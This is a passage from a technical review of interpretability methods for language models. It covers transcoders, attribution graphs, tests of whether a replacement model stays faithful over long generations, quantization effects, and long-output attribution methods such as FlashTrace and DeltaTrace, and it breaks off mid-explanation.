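Reconstruction error also doesn't reliably indicate how much a copy's predictions will differ from the original model's. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a much simpler copy of Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the strongest neurons in each MLP and training a single linear correction for its output. This copy reconstructed the MLPs' activity considerably worse than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original's in KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behavior. However, they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence,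 which may explain some of the copy's advantage.

### An exact match on one prompt

A replacement model differs too much from the original for some purposes, so to study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They first run the original on the prompt and record its activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the two changes they then make. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors, which rescale activity between layers, at their recorded values. They also add an error term at each layer and token to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's true output was 10 and the features supply 7, the error term supplies 3.

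The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activity and output exactly, regardless of the transcoder's quality. Even if every feature were useless, the error terms would supply the whole output.

The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how much of the model's computation the features capture. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the error terms. An edge shows how strongly one node directly affects another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

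Two scores measure how much a graph relies on features rather than error nodes. For a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The completeness score means that 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance for the output, came from features and prompt tokens, and the other 20% came from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it traces influence on the output back to its origin. In this graph, 61% of that influence started at the prompt and the rest started at error nodes.

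A longer path is more likely to pass through an error. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of the influence over two steps and 41% over four. Separate transcoders for each layer tend to produce graphs with longer paths, which probably explains why they scored almost as well on completeness for the same prompt, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Zhuo and colleagues found that their more accurate transcoders also scored higher on both measures.

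The scores do not measure what the graph misses by freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not the more interesting fact that attention picked out that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

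### What happens when something changes

Matching the model on one prompt doesn't show that the copy works the same way. A stronger test is to make the same change in both and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity at one token in both the original model and the local replacement model, then measured how each change spread through later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalized squared error was about 0.4.

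Over further layers, the effects in the copy and the original model gradually diverged in direction, and their sizes diverged so badly that the researchers call the result catastrophic. They suspect that the frozen normalization factors are the cause, since the original model would rescale a large change and the copy does not. Even with frozen attention and error terms, the copy is therefore reliable only for changes close to the prompt and only for a few layers.

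Predictions about particular features were more accurate. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, separate paths handle the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

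These experiments are a weaker test than they sound. The researchers usually changed groups of features together, often by more than the features' normal range, and chose the layers where the effect was largest. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is also almost certain to match the graph, so the meaningful test is whether the effects further along the path match too.

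### A thousand graphs

A researcher could build a local replacement model for each token of a 1,000-token answer. Because each one matches the original model exactly, together they may seem to explain the whole answer.

At each token, the researcher runs the original model again and takes new attention patterns and error terms from it. These corrections can keep the graphs accurate throughout a long generation, even if the features would soon diverge from the model without them. A thousand corrected graphs therefore don't show how long the features alone would continue to match the model.

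Each graph also treats the text before its token as fixed, as other explanations of single tokens do. Even together, the graphs for "late" and "taxi" don't describe what the model would have written after "early", because that text has different attention patterns and needs different error terms. The graphs describe only one run, and explaining why the story ends in a taxi also requires covering runs in which it doesn't.

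Joining the graphs is also hard. Even after Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a thousand graphs would have hundreds of thousands of nodes. The same idea may also appear as different features in different places. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand. Explaining a long answer would require a lot of this grouping, and the exact match doesn't extend to a person's summary of the graphs.

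The graphs are better suited to a single word that much depends on, such as a rhyme the model seems to have chosen in advance. A direct test for a whole text is to have the copy generate it without the corrections.

### Letting the copy write

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, ran such a test on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410m. They replaced a single MLP and left the rest of the network unchanged. They compared transcoders and sparse autoencoders with their own design, called a Mixture of Decoders. In a transcoder each feature adds one fixed pattern, so the output can only be a mix of a few patterns. The Mixture of Decoders instead chooses a few of its tens of thousands of small sublayers for each token:

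$$\hat{y} = \sum_{n} a_n\, W_n^{\top} z.$$

Here $z$ is the layer's full hidden activity, $W_n$ is the transformation that sublayer $n$ applies to it, and nearly all of the weights $a_n$ are zero. This design reconstructs the MLP more accurately, but its units are more complicated. It did about as well as transcoders in tests of whether single units track concepts such as a news topic.

Oldfield and colleagues took the first four words of 512 web texts as prompts and had the original model continue each one for 32 tokens. They then generated the continuations again with the replaced layer and plotted the share that was still identical after each number of words. This share can only fall as the text gets longer, because a continuation that has departed once never counts as identical again. It stayed far higher for the Mixture of Decoders than for the alternatives. They also printed the opening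 words of the first eight continuations for each model:

| Replacement for one MLP | Openings identical to the original, Pythia-410m | Openings identical to the original, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Decoders | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Transcoder | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In a sample of only eight examples, using a standard transcoder in just one layer changed most of the texts within a line. Some changes were slight and others were not, but a test for identical text counts them all as failures. In GPT-2's text, the capacity to handle refugees was "unprecedented", but with the Mixture of Decoders it was "at risk". In Pythia's text, British Columbia takes in $1.5 billion from oil and gas, but with a transcoder it "takes in the world".

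A much longer test comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They studied reasoning models, which developers make by giving an ordinary base model further training. Their copy keeps the reasoning model's attention but uses the base model's MLPs, and it adds a transcoder at each layer to imitate what the further training changed:

$$\text{MLP output} \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

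The copy's training also differed from that of Anthropic's transcoders. The loss includes the KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the model's. Another term penalizes any change in the final probabilities when activity from the lower layers of one network is passed through the upper layers of the other. The copy's transcoders therefore learn to work with each other's errors.

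On text written by the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the copy disagreed with the model's top token 9.2% to 13.6% of the time, depending on how many features were active. The base model alone disagreed 39.2% of the time, so about 61% agreement is possible without any explanation of the reasoning model. Combining the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs, without transcoders, gave 28.5% disagreement.

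The copy then generated its own answers to mathematics and science problems. These stayed coherent for thousands of tokens and were about as long as the original's, from around 4,000 tokens on one benchmark to 13,000 on another. At 32 billion parameters, the copy's accuracy was also close to the original's. A copy whose top token differs from the original's one time in ten would almost never reproduce a 4,000-token answer word for word, even if its answers are similar in length and quality. Similar accuracy is only limited evidence of faithfulness, since the copy and the original may get different problems right.

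Hu and colleagues also used the copy to predict how the original reasoning model would behave. They identified about 2.5% of the features as being behind words of hesitation such as "wait". Removing these features from the copy cut the length of its answers by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. When they suppressed the same features in the original, its answers also got shorter, with a slight loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the features affect whole answers and not just single tokens.

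The test covers only part of the model, because the base model's MLPs still do most of the computation and remain unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], more completely by replacing all 32 of its MLPs with transcoders, without error terms, and comparing the finished images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The generator makes an image in four steps, each starting from the result of the last, so errors can carry over. A reasoning model takes thousands of steps, and neither text experiment ran a language model with every MLP replaced.

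### The same output by different steps

A copy that passed such a test could still work differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example, in which a small network computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the network, using data in which one particular list appeared repeatedly. The transcoder developed a feature that recognizes this list and produces the whole answer at once, although the network processes the list like any other. Training favors this shortcut because the penalty for one active feature is smaller than the penalty for three.

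Olah points out that a transcoder can depart from the network's method only within a layer, because it has to reproduce the network's activity after every layer. The limit is looser for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write directly to later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a network whose workings are known exactly. It takes four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The researchers set the weights by hand so that it does this in two steps. The first layer has four neurons that detect differences:

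$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, for example, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. The second layer has one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the results of both layers. The copy's graph therefore shows the inputs causing the final answer in a single step, although in the network the answer depends on the intermediate results. Erasing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ after the first layer prevents the network from giving a positive answer, but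 the copy can still give one.

The training loss encourages this. An active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the loss, however many layers it writes to, while four features in four layers can add up to $4\lambda$. Computing everything early and writing the results forward therefore incurs a smaller penalty. Ameisen and colleagues had noted the risk themselves, but they also see an advantage in merging repeated steps into one feature, since models often pass the same information through many layers and merging makes the graphs much easier to read.

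Real models show some sign of the same effect. Gemma 2 2B has memorized a common software license and writes "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In a copy with a separate transcoder for each layer, general features for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features specific to selling. The cross-layer copy had no such verb features, and its graph looked like simple recall from the first two layers. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling". The same happened with a made-up license, so the features correspond to something the model uses. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain which graph is right without knowing the true mechanism.

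One reader of the work argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that two methods can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school do. Another reader doubted that the missing step was important, since one layer is enough to compute the function. The researchers answered that the copy is meant to show how the network solved the task, and the network used two steps.

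The first reader's test suits long outputs, because a model running freely soon produces text unlike anything in the transcoder's training data. But the test can't settle some questions, such as whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it. A copy that skips the model's intermediate steps would be misleading on that question even if it predicted every output.

None of the proposed remedies has been proven yet. The researchers suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Olah suggests also training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorized feature in the toy model, though Olah presents the result as preliminary.

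Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian to check transcoders that other researchers had trained. Across 13 of them, many features were close copies of single neurons, and in late layers these accounted for around half of all feature activity. These features matched the Jacobian of the original MLP, while most of the others did not. The others also varied more when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, though many of them still correspond to recognizable concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. A feature can therefore be easy to label and improve the reconstruction without being part of how the model computes its output.

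## Testing an explanation on whole generations

Researchers can use at least five tests to check whether a copy behaves like its model over long outputs. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss on fixed text | A text and both sets of next-token probabilities | How much worse the copy predicts the text, in nats per token |
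| Top-token agreement | The same | The share of positions where both prefer the same token |
| Identical text | A prompt, with both always taking their top token | The number of tokens before the first difference |
| Outcome agreement | A prompt and many rollouts from each | The difference in how often each outcome occurs |
| Agreement under intervention | Many rollouts from each, before and after the same change to both | The difference between the two shifts in outcome |

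The tests are ordered by how much passing them reveals about long outputs. A copy can still pass a later test and fail an earlier one. For example, it might always write "cab" where the original model writes "taxi" but reach the same final answers. An explanation in words gives no token probabilities, so only the last two tests can be used on it, with a person making the predictions.

### Averages that hide the important tokens

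Added loss can be zero even when a model and its copy would choose different words at every position. Suppose both give the actual next word of a human text a probability of 30% every time, so their losses are identical, but the most probable next word is always different for each. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen in a text of any length.

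One suggested test is to measure the copy's loss on text that the model wrote by always taking its top token. Wherever the copy's top token is different, the copy gives the model's token a probability of at most 50%, so its loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An average loss of 0.07 nats per token therefore means that their top tokens differ at no more than about 10% of positions.

KL divergence compares all the probabilities, but averaging it over a long generation can still hide the tokens that decide the answer. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution in which one token decides the answer. At that token, the model chooses algebra 80% of the time, which leads to the right answer, and geometry 20% of the time, which doesn't. A copy reverses these percentages and matches the model everywhere else. The divergence at that token is 0.83 nats, but the average is only 0.0008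 nats per token, and the top tokens agree at 99.9% of positions. Yet the model solves the problem 80% of the time and the copy 20%.

Quantized models provide evidence that real divergence is also concentrated. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, often 3 to 8 instead of 16, so that the network runs on cheaper hardware. Quantized models are no easier to interpret than the originals, but they are close copies, and researchers have tested many of them on long reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model with a 3-bit version of it on identical contexts. The two agreed most closely on mathematical and formatting tokens. They diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. Divergence rose with the original model's uncertainty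 about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

This concentration also makes KL averages from different texts hard to compare. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested 802 altered copies of 19 models. On school mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so the same KL average corresponds to fewer changed top tokens than on encyclopedia text. In 11% of pairs of copies measured on different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL average had more changed top tokens. Total variation distance misranked only 1% of pairs, and its average was close to the share of changed top tokens (median ratio 1.05).

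The calculation of KL can go wrong for the closest copies. A true KL divergence is never negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, returned a negative average for 24 of a quantized model's 28 layers when it ran at 16-bit precision.

Top-token agreement is easier to interpret than KL, but it counts harmless and disastrous changes equally. Felicio compressed a 4-billion-parameter model in two ways that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 33 percentage points, and the other raised it by 5. Very high agreement rates are also hard to tell apart, because with 16-bit arithmetic a typical model's top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of positions, and the order of tied tokens was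 arbitrary.

### Identical text and the noise floor

The test for identical text takes little computation, because the model and the copy share the same context until they first differ. Deiseroth and colleagues have the model write a continuation, run the copy over it once, and find the first position where the copy predicts a different token. The count of matching tokens stops there even if the difference is harmless, as in the Mixture of Decoders experiment.

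The model may also produce different text when given the same prompt again. Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the most likely token. The 1,000-token completions included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but a test for identical text counts the eight as failures.

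Two completions picked at random from the 1,000 would match less than 8% of the time. Even a perfect copy of the model, running on the same service, would therefore fail a test for identical text over 1,000 tokens more than 90% of the time.

The texts varied because the server handles requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The rewrite increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test on a smaller model.

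Fixing the order of additions lets a model reproduce its own output, but a mathematically perfect copy may add in a different order. The fair baseline for the copy is therefore still how much the model diverges from itself across machines.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose accuracy varied by up to 9% between machines. They ran it on 500 mathematics problems on 12 hardware configurations, always taking the most probable token. The answers to over 90% of the problems diverged at some point with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with a 32-bit format. In one example, the model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which made "have" the top token.

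The outcomes were much more stable than the texts. Even in the 16-bit format, accuracy on the 500 problems had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across configurations. The 9% figure came from a harder set of 30 problems, where one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random, as in normal use, and averaged 64 runs per problem on the harder set. The standard deviation across configurations then fell below one point for all four models they tested.

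Extra precision may not help two systems agree when they use different number formats. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit formats on identical hardware and got different texts. Their analysis predicts that doing more of the computation in 32 bits makes agreement worse. Recalculating only the final step in 32 bits, and only when the top two tokens were close, worked better, raising exact agreement by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the processor.

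### Comparing outcomes

Because wording changes so easily, it often makes more sense to compare outcomes, such as the final answer or the length of the reasoning. The researcher samples many rollouts from both the model and the copy and compares how often each outcome occurs. The main difficulty is the number of rollouts required.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 50 of 100 rollouts and the copy solves it in 60. The standard error of the difference is

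$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.07,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from the copy being 4 percentage points worse to it being 24 points better. The data are compatible with no difference at all. Even if the true rates are 50% and 60%, a standard significance test on 100 rollouts each would detect the difference only about three times in ten. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher needs about 390 rollouts from each. A five-point difference takes about 1,560. Equal results don't prove agreement either, because if both solve the problem 50 times in 100, the true rates could still differ by 14 points.

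A researcher can instead spread the rollouts over many problems, but then gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that most quantized models kept their accuracy within 1% of the original's while many of their individual answers changed. If a copy solves $g$ problems that the original fails, and fails $d$ problems that the original solves, then over $N$ problems

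$$\text{copy's score} = \text{original's score} + \frac{g-d}{N}.$$

With 20 gains and 20 losses, the score stays the same even though 40 results have changed.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) used this breakdown to explain why KL divergence is a poor guide to quality. They tested 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another on coding, mathematics and other tasks. Overall, versions with lower KL divergence scored higher. But among the versions closest to each original, neither KL divergence nor top-token agreement was significantly related to the overall score.

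This result is more encouraging for judging explanations than for choosing a good model. Explanations should be judged by $g+d$, because a copy that solves a problem the original fails is also unfaithful. Even among the closest versions, $g+d$ rose with KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other. Some of the changes counted in $g+d$ may be noise. If a model solves a problem half the time, two of its own runs will give different results half the time. The researcher should therefore compare the number of changes between the original and the copy with the number between two sets of the original's own runs.

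Close copies of a model can match its outcomes well over long traces. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) describes two mild forms of quantization as lossless for reasoning models, although quantization in general did more harm on harder tasks and to models trained with reinforcement learning. Lotfi and colleagues found that mild quantization largely preserved the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the length of its traces. On 500 competition mathematics problems, stronger quantization with one 3-bit method cut accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened the average trace from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Another 3-bit method cut accuracy to 71.6% and lengthened the average trace to 6,800 tokens.

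The worst 3-bit copy also failed in a different way from the original. Lotfi and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, after checking its judgments against their own. In 19 of its 72 wrong answers, the original had found the right answer and then abandoned it. The copy did this in 139 of its 265 wrong answers. Accuracy alone would not have shown this change, so it is worth comparing several outcomes.

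### Making the same change to both

A copy can match the model's outcomes for different reasons. Suppose the model starts with algebra 80% of the time because the problem contains an equation, while its copy does so 80% of the time on every problem. If the researcher replaces the equation with a diagram, the model switches to geometry but the copy doesn't. The strongest test is therefore to make the same change to both and compare how their outcomes shift. The change can be to the prompt, a sentence of the reasoning or a feature inside the network. Hu and colleagues ran a simple version of this test. They suppressed hesitation features in the original and a copy, and both wrote shorter answers. A stricter version would require both sets of answers to shorten by the same amount.

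The test needs even more rollouts, because it compares two differences. Suppose a change lowers the model's success rate from 60% to 50% and leaves the copy's at 60%. Detecting this mismatch 80% of the time takes about 760 rollouts in each of four groups, or about 3,000 in total. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, testing one change to one problem takes about 30 million tokens.

The result can also mislead if the change isn't equivalent in the original and the copy. A feature in the copy may not correspond exactly to anything in the original, and inserted text may be much less natural for one than for the other. Agreement on a few changes doesn't guarantee agreement on others.

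### Training a copy on its own mistakes

If a copy drifts in free running, a researcher can train it on the contexts it reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues developed a method for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the researcher records each situation and what the expert did.
2. The researcher trains a learner on these records.
3. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
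4. The researcher adds the new records to the old ones and retrains the learner on all of them.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 several times, the researcher keeps the version that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. Learners trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, but with DAgger it learned to get free.

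Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the idea to make interpretable copies of game-playing networks. Each copy is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state of the game that ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger's steps but gives each recorded situation $s$ a weight before training the tree:

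$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the network's expected reward if it plays on from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected reward if it first takes action $a$. Situations where a wrong move would greatly reduce this reward therefore count for more.

In an example from Bastani and colleagues, one copy disagrees with the network on only a tiny share of moves but earns no reward, while another disagrees on a much larger share and earns almost all of it. Counting disagreements favors the first copy, but VIPER's weighting favors the second. VIPER's trees played Atari Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, although they received a symbolic description of the game instead of the screen image. For a simpler version of Pong, the researchers checked mathematically whether the tree could ever lose. They found a case where it would, which they eliminated by making the paddle slightly longer.

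*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't follow such large trees in practice. Weighting by reward is also a problem. The second copy in the example plays well by making different moves from the network, so it explains the network's behavior poorly. Similarly, a proof that a tree never loses doesn't show that the network never loses. For explanation, it would be better to weight each situation by how much the choice there changes the outcome, for better or worse.

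DAgger is well suited to language models because a single pass of the model, which serves as the expert, over the copy's text gives the model's probabilities at every token. On-policy distillation trains a small student model on a larger teacher in this way. The student writes a text, the teacher computes its probabilities at each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

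A common choice is to train the student by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(student || teacher). This penalizes nonsense that only the student would write, but it barely penalizes omissions. If the teacher uses some strategy in 5% of its rollouts and the student never uses it but otherwise matches the teacher, the divergence is only about 0.05 nats. That rare strategy may be what a researcher wants to explain, so the student should train on the teacher's rollouts as well as its own. DAgger does this because it keeps the expert's original demonstrations in its training data.

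Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) appear to have come closest to applying this to interpretable components, in *FaithfulSAE*. They trained sparse autoencoders on text that the original model generated from an empty prompt, usually about 100 million tokens, and compared them with autoencoders trained on web text. In five of seven models, the autoencoders trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of features that responded often to random strings of tokens. Simple classifiers that used activity reconstructed by these autoencoders were also the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. But in most models, retraining from a different random start reproduced fewer of the same features than it did with web text. The researchers didn't test reasoning models.

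This method uses contexts that the original model produces, but not those that the replacement model reaches after its own mistakes. A full version of DAgger would let the replacement model write, run the original on that text, and retrain the transcoders to match the original's activity and probabilities there. This might reduce drift considerably, but it would also reward any shortcut that reproduces the original's text, such as the lookup tables that cross-layer transcoders learned in the toy network. Researchers would need to test the replacement model with interventions not used in its training to check that it still works in the same way as the original.

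## Tracing a long output back to its sources

In attribution, the researcher runs the model itself on a text and divides the credit for one part of the text among the earlier parts. This doesn't require a copy of the model.

### Credit for one token

The simplest way to find which earlier words influenced a model's choice of "taxi" in "The train was late, so Maria took a taxi home" is to remove each earlier word in turn, run the model again and record how far the probability of "taxi" falls. Other methods need fewer runs. Some use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, and others trace how information flows through the network.

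FlashTrace, a method that Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, designed for long outputs, traces information flow. At each layer, a token's activity $y$ is a sum of contributions, including one from each earlier token that attention reads. The score of a contribution $z$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the numbers in a list, ignoring their signs. If $y$ is (3, 1) and the contribution is (2, 0), removing it leaves (1, 1). The total size falls from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) scores zero, because removing it would make the total larger. Adding up the scores over all layers gives each earlier token a share of the credit. Pan and colleagues point out that this share measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, which is not the same as its causal effect.

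### Two problems with long outputs

The first problem is computing time. Most methods explain one token at a time, so an output of 5,000 tokens needs 5,000 separate attributions, each covering everything written so far. Pan and colleagues estimate that a standard gradient method can take over 10 hours for an output of this length. The fastest existing method they timed took more than 38 minutes.

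The second problem is that reasoning tokens get credit that could be traced further back to the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists the prices of eight items, the model's reasoning adds them up and reaches "the total is 102", and the answer is "102". Nearly all the credit for the answer goes to the "102" in the reasoning. This is correct in the sense that the model took the number from there, but it doesn't show which prices the model used.

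Pan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Qwen3-8B. The model had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through irrelevant text, where one variable is given a value, a second is set equal to the first, and so on. The researchers knew which tokens were the evidence, so they could measure recovery, the share of these tokens that an attribution method ranks in the top 10% of input tokens. Recovery was 26% when the model answered directly, but under 10% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

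The ranking left out tokens the model had written, so the reasoning alone could not have pushed the evidence down the list. The order of the input tokens must also have become less accurate. However, the demonstration used a single example, and the paper's main text and appendix name different attribution methods for it.

### Explaining the whole answer at once

FlashTrace reduces the cost by treating the answer as a single target. It first adds up the activity of all the tokens in the answer, a span $S$:

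$$Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i.$$

It then needs the total contribution of each earlier token $j$ to this sum. In one attention head, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is $\alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$, where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a long vector that depends only on the source token. The vector is therefore the same in every term and can come out of the sum:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}.$$

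If three answer tokens attend to "late" with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, "late" contributes a total of 0.8 times its vector. The program computes this vector once instead of three times, then applies the same score as before to the totals.

For a context of $N$ tokens, a target of $M$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers, the work in each layer falls from about $M \times N \times D$ operations to $N \times (M + D)$. With a target of 5,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this is about 2,250 times fewer operations. The compute-intensive vector calculations no longer grow with target length, although the program still has to add up $M$ attention weights for each source. In a timing test, FlashTrace explained 5,000 tokens in under 20 seconds.

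Adding tokens together also loses information. Opposite activity at two tokens can cancel out, although Pan and colleagues found no sign that this harmed their results. They found that when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, some of it drops out of the top ranks, and that formatting and connecting words can receive too much credit. They advise treating the results in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

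### Passing credit back through the reasoning

To deal with absorption, FlashTrace repeats the attribution. The first pass divides the credit for the answer between the input and the reasoning. The second pass takes the reasoning as its target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it has just received, and divides that credit in the same way. Each further hop does this again with whatever credit is still in the reasoning. If $w^{(k)}$ is the credit that pass $k$ gives to the input tokens and $\rho_k$ is the fraction it leaves in the reasoning, then

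$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose each pass moves 10% of the credit still in the reasoning to the input. The input then has 10% of the total credit after one pass, 19% after two and 27% after three. Reaching 90% takes 22 passes. Pan and colleagues used only one hop after the first pass in their main experiments, which in this example would leave 81% of the credit in the reasoning. The ranking of input tokens can still be right if that credit would have gone to much the same tokens.

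The usual way to test a ranking is deletion. The researcher masks the input tokens from highest ranked to lowest, 5% at a time. After each step, the model recomputes the probability of its original response. The deletion score, called RISE, is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so lower scores are better. A variant called MAS adds a penalty when the credit given to the masked tokens doesn't match the size of the fall in probability.

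By this measure, the extra hops did not help. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no extra hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. An older flow-tracing method, which scores each answer token separately and then averages, got 0.146. FlashTrace's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come from adding up the target first rather than from following the reasoning. Pan and colleagues also ran a version that traces every reasoning token individually, which scored 0.116 but took about 15 times as long.

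### Dividing a measured change

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, start from a measured effect instead of tracing information. They keep the response fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$F(x) = \sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. They compute this score for the original prompt and again with all the source tokens masked, which means replaced with the token that normally marks the end of a text. If the score falls from −20 to −32, the source tokens together are worth 12 nats, and DeltaTrace divides these 12 nats among them.

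Ordinary derivatives can't give the exact effect of masking, because they describe only very small changes. Suppose one step in the network squares its input, and masking changes that input from 3 to 1. The output falls from 9 to 1, a change of 8. The derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts a change of 6 × 2 = 12. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4, and gets the correct change of 4 × 2 = 8.

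Attention multiplies a weight $P$ by a value $V$, and masking can change both at once. DeltaTrace splits the change in their product using the averages of the two runs:

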